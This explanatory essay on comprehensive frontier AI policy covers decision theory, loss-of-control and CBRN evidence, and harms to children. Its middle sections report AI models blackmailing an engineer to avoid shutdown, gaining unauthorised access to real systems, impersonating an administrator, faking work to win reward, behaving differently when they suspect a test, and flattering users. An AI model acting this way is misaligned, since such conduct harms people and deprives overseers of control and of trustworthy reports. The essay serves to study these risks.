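# Superalignment, CBRN risk, child safety, consumer welfare and mass unemployment: can frontier AI policy settle them together?

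## What would a comprehensive frontier AI policy have to do?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the few companies that build them. General-purpose means that the same model can write software, explain a tax form and keep a lonely teenager company. Some definitions include danger as a criterion. *Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025), for example, uses an older definition in which frontier systems are those that could pose severe risks to public safety and global security. A policy that must also protect consumers and office workers needs the broader definition.

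These models raise at least five kinds of problems. Superalignment is the problem of making AI systems much more capable than people reliably act as intended. The word comes from OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a research team of that name and gave it four years and a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. Developers train current models partly through human judgements of the models' output, but OpenAI expected that people would be unable to judge the output of systems much smarter than themselves. The potential harm is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

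CBRN risk is the risk that AI helps someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This risk may come from a model doing exactly what its user wants. Analysts use "uplift" to mean how much more a person can do with the model than with other available tools, such as a search engine. Child safety means protecting minors from harm by AI products, including self-harm content, sexual content and emotional dependence.

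Consumer welfare means price, quality and choice in antitrust law, and fair and honest treatment in consumer protection law. A free chatbot with ten good rivals could raise no antitrust concerns and still mislead its users about what happens to their data. Algorithmic pricing, where a company uses AI to charge different customers different prices for the same product, can raise both kinds of concern. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, add that the practice can invade privacy, and can discriminate where the higher prices track race or religion.

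Mass unemployment, finally, is job loss from AI so large or lasting that ordinary retraining and unemployment insurance cannot absorb it. It can happen just because models are good at the work, even if nobody misuses them and none malfunction.

Experts usually put these problems in different categories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places biological and chemical weapons under malicious use, loss of control under malfunctions, and disruption of labour markets under systemic risks. OpenAI's announcement likewise distinguished superalignment from the company's existing work on misuse, economic disruption and overreliance. Anyone who wants one policy for all five should therefore justify it and explain what making it would involve.

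### Lindblom's official

Charles Lindblom's classic account of comprehensive policymaking, in *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959), describes a method he thought nobody could follow. His example is an administrator who has to set policy on inflation. The administrator might start by listing all related values in order of importance, such as jobs for everyone, fair business profits, the safety of small savings and the avoidance of a stock market crash. He would then rate every possible outcome by how much of these values it attains, which requires knowing how much of each value is equal to how much of every other. Next he would outline all possible policies, from abolishing prices and markets under strict central control to removing every public control, and compare them systematically using the theory of prices. Finally, he would choose the policy that maximises his values.

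Lindblom called this the rational-comprehensive method. The University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, a teaching page on the article, reproduces his list of its features. Officials clarify their values before they analyse policies. They isolate the ends and then look for means to fit them. They count a policy as good only if they can show it to be the most appropriate means to those ends. Their analysis takes in every important relevant factor, and it often leans heavily on theory. (Lindblom set out the method in order to defend a rival, incrementalism, which comes up with its critics under the question "Is it better to go step by step?")

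In AI policy, "comprehensive" often means something weaker than it does for Lindblom. Miles Brundage, in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, recalls asking in late 2024 for comprehensive US regulation by the end of 2025, and settles for triage now that the date has passed. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls for a "comprehensive federal framework" that would build on an emerging consensus about frontier safety. Both use the word mostly to describe how much the law should cover, while Lindblom uses it to describe how officials reach a decision. A legislature could cover all five problems by combining five unrelated bills, without ever comparing the problems.

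### The same steps for frontier AI

Put frontier AI in the place of inflation. The official now needs four things: weights, options, forecasts and a rule for choosing.

The weights must specify how much of one harm equals how much of another, such as how many lost jobs would be acceptable in exchange for cutting the chance of loss of control by one in a thousand. Ranking the values by importance is not enough, because a ranking leaves open whether a large gain on the third value makes up for a small loss on the first. The official cannot infer the weights from an election either. Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, points out that people who vote for a candidate need not share that candidate's view on any particular issue, and that most policy choices never come up in a campaign. People also disagree about which things are ends and which are means. Some voters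 want lower taxes for their own sake, while others want them as a way to reach full employment. Similarly, an antitrust lawyer may value a market with many competing AI developers for its own sake, while a weapons expert will ask only how many more places there are from which a dangerous model could leak.

The options are easier to list than to compare. Curl and Rozenshtein distinguish seven points at which government can intervene: chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, businesses that deploy applications, supporting platforms, and end users. Fourie cites a standard classification of policy instruments into four kinds: information, formal rules, money, and the government's own staff and institutions. Applying four kinds of instrument at seven points to five problems gives 140 combinations, each of which may include several measures. Many of these combinations make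 no sense. But if measures affect each other, the official has to judge whole packages instead of considering each combination separately. With a plain yes or no for each combination, there are 2<sup>140</sup> possible packages, more than 10<sup>42</sup>. Even if measures interact only in pairs, there are 9,730 pairs to examine. The extremes also belong on the list, as they did for inflation. Examples are a ban on training any more capable model and the repeal of every rule specific to AI.

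The official then needs to forecast how each package would affect each problem. Lindblom's administrator could at least use price theory. No comparable theory connects the training of a model to the supply of pathogens, the mood of a fourteen-year-old and the wages of bookkeepers, and for some of the five problems even the measurements are missing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in a critical markup of OpenAI's blueprint, noted that loss of control and even CBRN capability lack agreed evaluation methods. The blueprint leaves a US government centre to develop these methods later, together with the firms whose models it would measure. Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, finds that the United States cannot reliably measure the risks of frontier AI, has not agreed on how to act on them, and lacks an institution designed for either job.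 Curl and Rozenshtein give a different reason why effects on work are hard to forecast. Models' abilities have grown fast and unevenly, so a job that looked safe one year may not look safe the next.

Forecasts of AI risk do improve over time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that in 2023 and 2024 his company expected dangers from biological weapons and autonomous misbehaviour but could not tell what form they would take. It feared that early laws would create pointless paperwork and miss the real risks, so it backed transparency rules. By 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for mandatory tests. It is hard to say whether this helps an official trying to make comprehensive policy, since the prospect of better forecasts is also a reason to wait, and waiting has risks. The International AI Safety Report calls this the evidence dilemma.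 *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) explains that governments that act too early can entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

Last comes the rule. Write h<sub>1</sub>(p) to h<sub>5</sub>(p) for the expected harm from each of the five problems under package p, and w<sub>1</sub> to w<sub>5</sub> for the weights. The simplest rule tells the official to pick the package that makes

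w<sub>1</sub>h<sub>1</sub>(p) + w<sub>2</sub>h<sub>2</sub>(p) + w<sub>3</sub>h<sub>3</sub>(p) + w<sub>4</sub>h<sub>4</sub>(p) + w<sub>5</sub>h<sub>5</sub>(p)

as small as possible. A fuller version would add a term for the benefits of AI that the package destroys; without it, a total ban looks much too good. Even then the rule assumes that weights stay the same however bad things get, which is doubtful for jobs, since the ten-millionth lost job may do more damage than the first. It also assumes that expected harm is the right quantity when one of the harms might be the end of humanity. An official who rejects either assumption could set a ceiling for each harm instead, but then has to say what to do when no package stays under all five.

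### Why try at all?

Given all this, why would anyone want to decide the five together? The best reason is that deciding them separately can go wrong in a way that no separate decision-maker will notice. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. **Common Cause:** the same few models, from the same few companies, cause all five problems.
2. **Interaction:** a remedy for one problem can make another problem worse or better.
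3. **Scarcity:** budgets, expert staff and legislative time run out, so what goes to one problem does not go to another.
4. **Joint Failure:** therefore decisions that each look sensible alone can add up to a bad whole.

A toy case shows how Joint Failure follows from Interaction. A child-safety committee can adopt a measure that helps children by 3 units and hurts consumers by 5, and a consumer committee can adopt one that helps consumers by 3 and hurts children by 5. Each committee considers only its own goal, so both adopt their measures. Children and consumers each end up 2 units worse off than if neither committee had acted, which is bad however the two groups are weighted. If the consumer measure instead hurt children by only 2, children would gain 1 overall while consumers would still lose 2, and whether the result was bad would depend on the weights. The argument therefore works without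 a common scale in the clearest cases, but not in every case, and how widely it applies depends on the question "Can the five problems be ranked on one scale?"

The test of Common Cause is whether a single framework can cover all five problems, and there are reasons to doubt it. The problems may not all come from frontier models, since the companion app that a child grows attached to may run on a small or outdated one. A shared source also does not guarantee a shared remedy. Amodei addresses biological weapons, loss of control and lasting job loss in one essay, but his remedies for job loss are quite different from those for the other two. Outside testers would examine large models for risks from biological weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and the government could block a model only on those four grounds. For job loss, he proposes better statistics, wage insurance,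 tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and, if necessary, long-term income support. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a regime for AI in general is probably out of reach for now and that governments should focus on the frontier, which would exclude a companion app running on a small or outdated model.

Measures against one problem could plausibly affect the others. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that spreading AI among more firms may make enforcement harder, and that limits on dangerous capabilities may damage useful ones. "When does a measure against one problem worsen or ease another?" covers how often this happens among the five problems, and how badly.

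Scarce legislative time could justify considering these problems together even if their remedies didn't affect each other. Lindblom lists, among the accepted norms of budgeting, the rule that nobody should make a final spending decision until all claims on the budget can be considered. The same reasoning applies to a legislature's calendar. Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to act. But by Curl and Rozenshtein's count, US state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, so legislative time across the fifty states may be less scarce than Congress's pace suggests. The evidence on scarcity is discussed under "How do experts and the public rank them, and does attention to one cost the others?"

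The four premises establish only that separate decisions can be bad in combination. To conclude that officials should decide everything together, we need a fifth premise, **Capacity**, which is that officials who try will find a better overall policy. "What happened when lawmakers tried to cover everything?" tests Capacity against the record, and "Is it better to go step by step?" tests it against the alternative.

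### Bounded rationality

Herbert Simon raised the oldest doubt about Capacity. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), set out what the classical model of rational choice requires of a decision-maker. She must know all the alternatives and know, or be able to compute, what follows from each. She must also be certain how she will value those consequences, now and in the future, and have a consistent measure for comparing them, however unlike they are. Most of these requirements are already on the official's shopping list. The new one is certainty about future values, which matters here because a public that is unconcerned about emotional dependence on chatbots today may think very differently once a generation has grown up with them.

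People fall short of all this, but they reason as well as their limited knowledge and ability to calculate allow. Simon called this bounded rationality.

Simon had run into the problem in 1934–35 while studying Milwaukee's playgrounds, which the school board and the city's public works department managed jointly. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on aims, yet they kept quarrelling over how to divide money between maintenance and play supervision. According to his economics books, they should have balanced the marginal return on one against that on the other. They couldn't, because nobody could measure what an extra dollar bought in either use, and the two men had incompatible pictures of what a playground was. One saw a green oasis in a grey city, the other a place where children play together with adult help. Officials who look at a frontier model are in much the same position,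 with different pictures of it, none of them wrong. A weapons analyst sees a source of uplift, a consumer agency sees a product with a price and a sales pitch, and a labour ministry sees a substitute for clerks.

Simon thought that people cope by satisficing, which means deciding what would be good enough and taking the first option they find that meets that standard. He thought they also replace abstract goals with tangible ones and divide the work among specialists. Governments already divide the five problems this way. Lindblom replied in 1961 that dividing the work eases the limits people face but doesn't remove them. Someone at the top still has to coordinate the specialists and deal with whatever they could not separate, and each group of specialists drifts towards its own goals. He suspected that attempting a still more ambitious overview might make decisions worse.

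A recent study of AI policy offers some evidence of these limits. Gaikwad and colleagues interviewed nine members of the council that advises North Carolina on AI, before and after the state published an AI roadmap with 25 recommendations in July 2026. They added bounded rationality to their framework only after the first interviewees described making decisions with whatever knowledge, staff and time they had. One member said the state had paced some commitments because they "would require too much effort and human capacity" from the people carrying them out. Nine people in one state are a small sample, and a national government has more staff. But it would also have a much harder task, since much of North Carolina's roadmap concerns the state's own use of AI.

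A capable AI model may well loosen some of these bounds by helping an official list policy packages and trace their effects. Simon himself expected decision theorists' advice to change as computers grew more powerful. But AI would not settle how many jobs a child's safety is worth, because people disagree about that and more computation would not resolve the disagreement. An official who looks for a good enough policy instead of the best one still has to decide what counts as good enough on each of the five issues. For loss of control or a biological weapon, that requires some idea of how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

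## How serious are loss of control and CBRN risk?

No loss of control over an AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, and no known attack with a weapon of mass destruction has succeeded because of AI. Estimates of either risk must therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as how models behave in tests and how much they help people in trials. Much more of this evidence is available in December 2026 than two years earlier, and it is mixed.

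### Why supervision gets harder

The human judgements that developers train on are commonly comparisons between a model's answers. A second program learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the model is then trained to give answers that this program scores highly. This process rewards the model for winning approval, which matches quality only as long as the judges can tell good work from bad.

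A toy model shows how training can come to favour faking a task over doing it properly as tasks get harder. Suppose honest work earns the reward with probability q, while work that only looks finished earns it unless the supervisor spots the flaw, which happens with probability c. Training favours the fake whenever 1 − c > q. On an easy task, q might be 0.95 and c might be 0.9, so honest work earns the reward 95% of the time and the fake 10%. On a task at the edge of the AI's ability and beyond the supervisor's, q might be 0.4 and c might be 0.3, so honest work earns the reward 40% of the time and the fake 70%.

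Checking work is often easier than doing it, which helps people supervise models more capable than they are. Someone who could never have found a proof can still have a computer verify it, but no computer can verify a business plan or a model's advice on how to make its successor safe. OpenAI's superalignment team hoped to hand much of this work to an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one. The team also tested whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one. In an experiment published in December 2023, it had a model about as capable as GPT-2 label examples, then trained the far more capable GPT-4 on those labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 ended up close to the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor but below what it could do with correct labels. The method worked much less well for learning human preferences, which is closer to the task of aligning advanced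 models.

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, before its planned four years were up, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike wrote at the time that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He then moved to Anthropic, where he contributed to one of the most detailed public studies of what alignment training can do.

### What alignment training achieves

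In fictional scenarios, models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct such behavior. They used three tests of this type, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

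The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also gave its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. The best training data hardly resembled the tests. It consisted of conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice, and it produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth of the data. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate went back up to 19%.

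Kutasov and colleagues trace the original problem mostly to a gap in training. Nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of chat, while the tests had the model acting on its own with software tools. They think that in an unfamiliar setting the model fell back on patterns from the text it first learned from, including science fiction about dangerous machines. Developers can fill a gap like this once they know about it, but they can't list every situation a model will face, and filling one gap can hide others. After training on scenarios like the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but that score alone made it look safer than it was, because in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

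This success may not carry over well to other models and settings. Lindsey (2026), a member of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier study, which showed that good generalisation is possible on older models, not that it is normal.

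If training is unreliable, developers need to catch bad behaviour as it happens. One way is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they act, but this too is getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team has therefore put more effort into inspecting models' internal activity.

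### The incidents of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, most evidence of serious misbehaviour came from invented scenarios. That summer, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

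Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during the company's own testing. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe, though an earlier search of about 141,000 had missed one of the four cases. In July, an OpenAI agent under testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI responded by slowing its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. By the end of September, a Senate subcommittee was holding a hearing on "rogue AI", where Chris Painter discussed the Hugging Face case and similar patterns across the industry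 (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and sceptics doubt that we can learn much about catastrophes from them. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects that the word "rogue" treats software like a person and obscures more important issues. Perhaps the incidents also mostly show careless testing, since the testers had turned safeguards off and, by choice or by mistake, left internet access on, and some of the models had been given false information about where they were. Anthropic itself leaned this way at first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists among criticisms of the company a letter to Congress that blamed the configuration error rather than misaligned goals, and that Anthropic later walked back.

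The UK institute's follow-up makes the careless-testing explanation harder to accept, at least for the institute's own case. The institute replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often described such an attack as harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would hold outside a test. Dropping the word "rogue" wouldn't change the problem, since loss of control depends on what people can still do, whatever goes on inside the system. Moody also finds parts of the record worrying, such as OpenAI agents impersonating a website's administrator.

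Other optimists point out that today's models usually behave well. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), considered most current models "pretty well aligned" and would probably have trusted the considered values of one of them, Claude 3 Opus, over those of a median human. He was still very worried about future systems. At the pessimistic extreme, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) defend the forecast in the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both camps can agree that a current chatbot behaves well, but they disagree about whether methods that work on systems people can still check will keep working on systems they can't.

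### How low is a "low" risk?

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a security blog's guide to the company's risk report (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

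Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives several reasons for rating the risk "low". It claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misbehaviour Anthropic knows about will probably do little harm, and that severe misalignment across all settings is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It adds that safeguards should limit the damage if some of this turns out to be wrong. The limitations it lists include the possibility that abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

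METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

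Whether the risk stays low as models improve depends largely on why it is low now. Safeguards or alignment training that work today could also contain the risk from more capable models. But if the main reason is limited capability, the risk will rise unless safeguards or alignment training improve enough to offset this.

This reassurance appears to be weakening. When METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the model did so well that the tasks could not establish an upper limit to its abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, again found that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July had been low, but found it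 plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. AI that speeds up AI research would shorten the period in which limited capability keeps people safe.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, goes further and doubts that anyone can measure this risk properly yet. Methods are not settled, and when companies publish scores on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra thinks it is hard to set a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. A rating of "low" is therefore a judgement by well-informed people, and an official should not treat it like a measured accident rate.

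### Measuring uplift

The evidence on CBRN risk looks more like ordinary science. Nearly all public studies are about biology, partly because the main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is getting the fissile material, which a chatbot can't supply.

Researchers often start by giving a model questions from specialists' daily work and comparing its score with the specialists' own. These tests are cheap, and developers can repeat them for every new model. But they don't measure uplift, which depends on what a person can do with the model's answers. To measure uplift, researchers run controlled trials in which they randomly assign novices to work with AI models or with only the internet, and compare how the two groups do.

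Models make a large difference to how well novices do biology tasks at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the task sets also had scores from experts who could use the internet but no models, and the novices with models beat the experts on three of them. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

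Earlier laboratory studies of AI assistance, such as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) from Los Alamos National Laboratory, were short or very small. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much bigger trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. Random assignment gave 77 of them access to the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, while the other 76 had only the internet.

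The main result was null. Four of the 77 participants with models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models and weak evidence for a modest one. Only nine people finished, so the trial had little power on its main question. Even if the models had truly doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would more likely than not have missed it. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the fact, and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which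 includes no effect. Participants with AI models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

### Why the laboratories added safeguards anyway

The companies added safeguards before they had proof of uplift. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make CBRN weapons. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology as a precaution. In August it did the same for the reasoning version of GPT-5, and Google took precautions with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model had reached an early warning level for CBRN uplift. The measures vary but typically include classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content and block it.

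Anthropic has since given more specific reasons. In an October 2026 reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Dario Amodei says the company has very strong biological safeguards because it has seen concerning results in uplift trials. He adds that it has detected and blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. The public cannot check much of this, and an announced safeguard may not work. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company disclosed that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in one of its chemical and biological classifiers. The discovery led Anthropic to raise its risk rating for that period, though not above "low".

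Sceptics about CBRN risk can make a good case from the bench trial. Much of the relevant information was public before chatbots existed, and novices lack hands-on practice, equipment and patience. Very few people want to cause mass death, and fewer still would spend years learning how. On this view, the impressive scores on computer-based tasks do not measure the main obstacles.

One reply is that the trial tested models from mid-2025, which by December 2026 are several generations old. Another is that it tested novices. Nobody has published a comparable trial with people who already have some training, and they may be better at getting useful help out of a model. A further reply concerns what trials can measure at all. Write the expected number of deaths per year as

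n × s × d

where n is the number of serious attempts, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d is the average number of deaths when one does. A trial can at best estimate how a model changes s. Easy access to expert help might also raise n, by tempting people who would otherwise never have tried, or raise d. The sceptics' point that few people want to do this is a reason to think n is small, but when d could be in the millions, a small n is not enough to settle the matter.

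### Estimating what has never happened

Officials can estimate the risk of car accidents by counting past ones, but there have been no AI catastrophes to count, and their absence is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe had stayed the same since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, four years without one would rule out only a yearly chance above about 53%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The chance has surely not stayed the same, since the models of 2022 could do very little of what worries people now.

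The remaining evidence is expert opinion, and the experts disagree widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI specialists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on shorter-term questions) spent months trying to persuade each other. In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The institute later asked experts in biology and biosecurity about human-caused epidemics, both accidental and deliberate.

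| Who answered | Event | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same outcome, because people cannot control AI | 10% |
| Biology and biosecurity experts, 2025 | A human-caused epidemic kills over 100,000 people, per year | 0.3% |
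| The same experts | The same event, if AI matches a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |

The specialists' estimate for extinction is about eight times the superforecasters', and months of argument hardly narrowed the gap. In the survey of AI researchers, those asked about loss of control of AI ending or permanently disempowering humanity gave a higher median than those asked about AI doing so in any way. The first event can't be more probable than the second, because loss of control is only one of the ways the second could happen. Different people answered the two questions, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Estimates this sensitive to wording are a shaky basis for a ranking, a problem covered under "Can the five problems be ranked on one scale?"

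The estimates are also dated. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI did so in July 2025. This is a reason to trust the specialists somewhat more on AI, and to suspect that both groups underestimated how fast it would progress. Most of the biosecurity experts also did not expect a model to match the virologists until after 2030, but testing in spring 2025 indicated that one already had. They estimated that once this happened the yearly risk would be 1.5%, five times the baseline, but that strong safeguards on models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders could bring it back down to 0.4%.

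Either harm could also be irreversible. Nobody can recall a pathogen or bring back the people it kills, but an epidemic usually leaves a government that can investigate and change the law. Losing control of an AI system more capable than people might leave nobody able to change anything. A government can therefore rely on learning from its mistakes only if the early ones are small. The incidents of 2026 were small enough to learn from, and the UK institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests.

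## How serious are the harms to children, consumers and workers?

Hundreds of millions of people already use AI products, so there is plenty of evidence on harms to children, consumers and workers in surveys, complaints, court filings and payroll records. It is hard to tell how much of this harm would have happened without AI, since teenagers died by suicide, swindlers phoned pensioners and graduates failed to find work long before ChatGPT.

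### How a chatbot can harm a child

Some teenagers talk to general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and others use companion apps such as Character.AI, where they chat with invented characters that stay in role. Both kinds of product carry many of the same risks.

One risk is that models agree with users when they should not, because training that rewards models for winning approval also rewards agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then its main model, because it made the model too flattering. Agreeing with a user who writes that nobody would miss him can do more harm than flattering his essay. Developers train models to point such users to a crisis line, but OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that this training can become less reliable in long conversations, which lonely teenagers are likely to have.

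Another harm is dependence. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In about two out of five, the app replied with tactics such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that they would miss out. In experiments with adults, such replies raised engagement after the goodbye as much as 14-fold.

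The third harm is sexual content. In August 2025 Reuters published internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real and removed the passages. Image tools can also harm children who have never used them, because anyone can use the tools to make sexual pictures of a child. Making such a picture is a harm in itself, so nobody has to prove what it led to. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that xAI's Grok produced about 23,000 sexualised images that appeared to show children in 11 days around the new year of 2026. The total is rough because the group extrapolated it from a sample of 20,000 images.

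The same group tested ChatGPT for *Fake Friend* (2025), using prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. It judged 53% of 1,200 replies harmful. The researchers chose prompts likely to draw harmful replies and sent them through the interface for software developers, so the figure measures how the model responds to such prompts but is weak evidence of how often children see harmful replies.

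### How many children, and how much distress?

The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. It found that 64% used chatbots and 28% did so every day. ChatGPT was by far the most widely used, at 59%, while 9% used Character.AI. In a later report on the same age group, Pew found that 12% had turned to chatbots for emotional support or advice.

Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, surveyed 1,060 teenagers for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) and found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% did so at least a few times a month. About a third of the users found these conversations at least as satisfying as talking to friends. The 72% is hard to reconcile with Pew's 9% for the best-known companion app unless many of the teenagers counted ordinary chatbots as companions. They may have been right to if they used ChatGPT as a friend,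 but then the survey isn't evidence that most teenagers use apps built for companionship.

OpenAI published the most detailed company disclosure in October 2025. It estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people.

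That number is hard to interpret without a baseline. About 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, and in the 2023 federal survey of high school students the figure was 20%. A tenth of humanity uses the product, so many of its users will be in distress whether or not it makes anyone worse. OpenAI also produced the estimates with its own classifiers, warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect, and did not give separate figures for minors.

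### The lawsuits

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued the company and described the relationship as emotionally and sexually abusive (Fortune, 2025). In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. By then Character.AI had barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters.

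The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him in planning and taking his own life. OpenAI answered in court that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate, since a chatbot can repeatedly direct a user to seek help and still give him dangerous responses in the same conversations.

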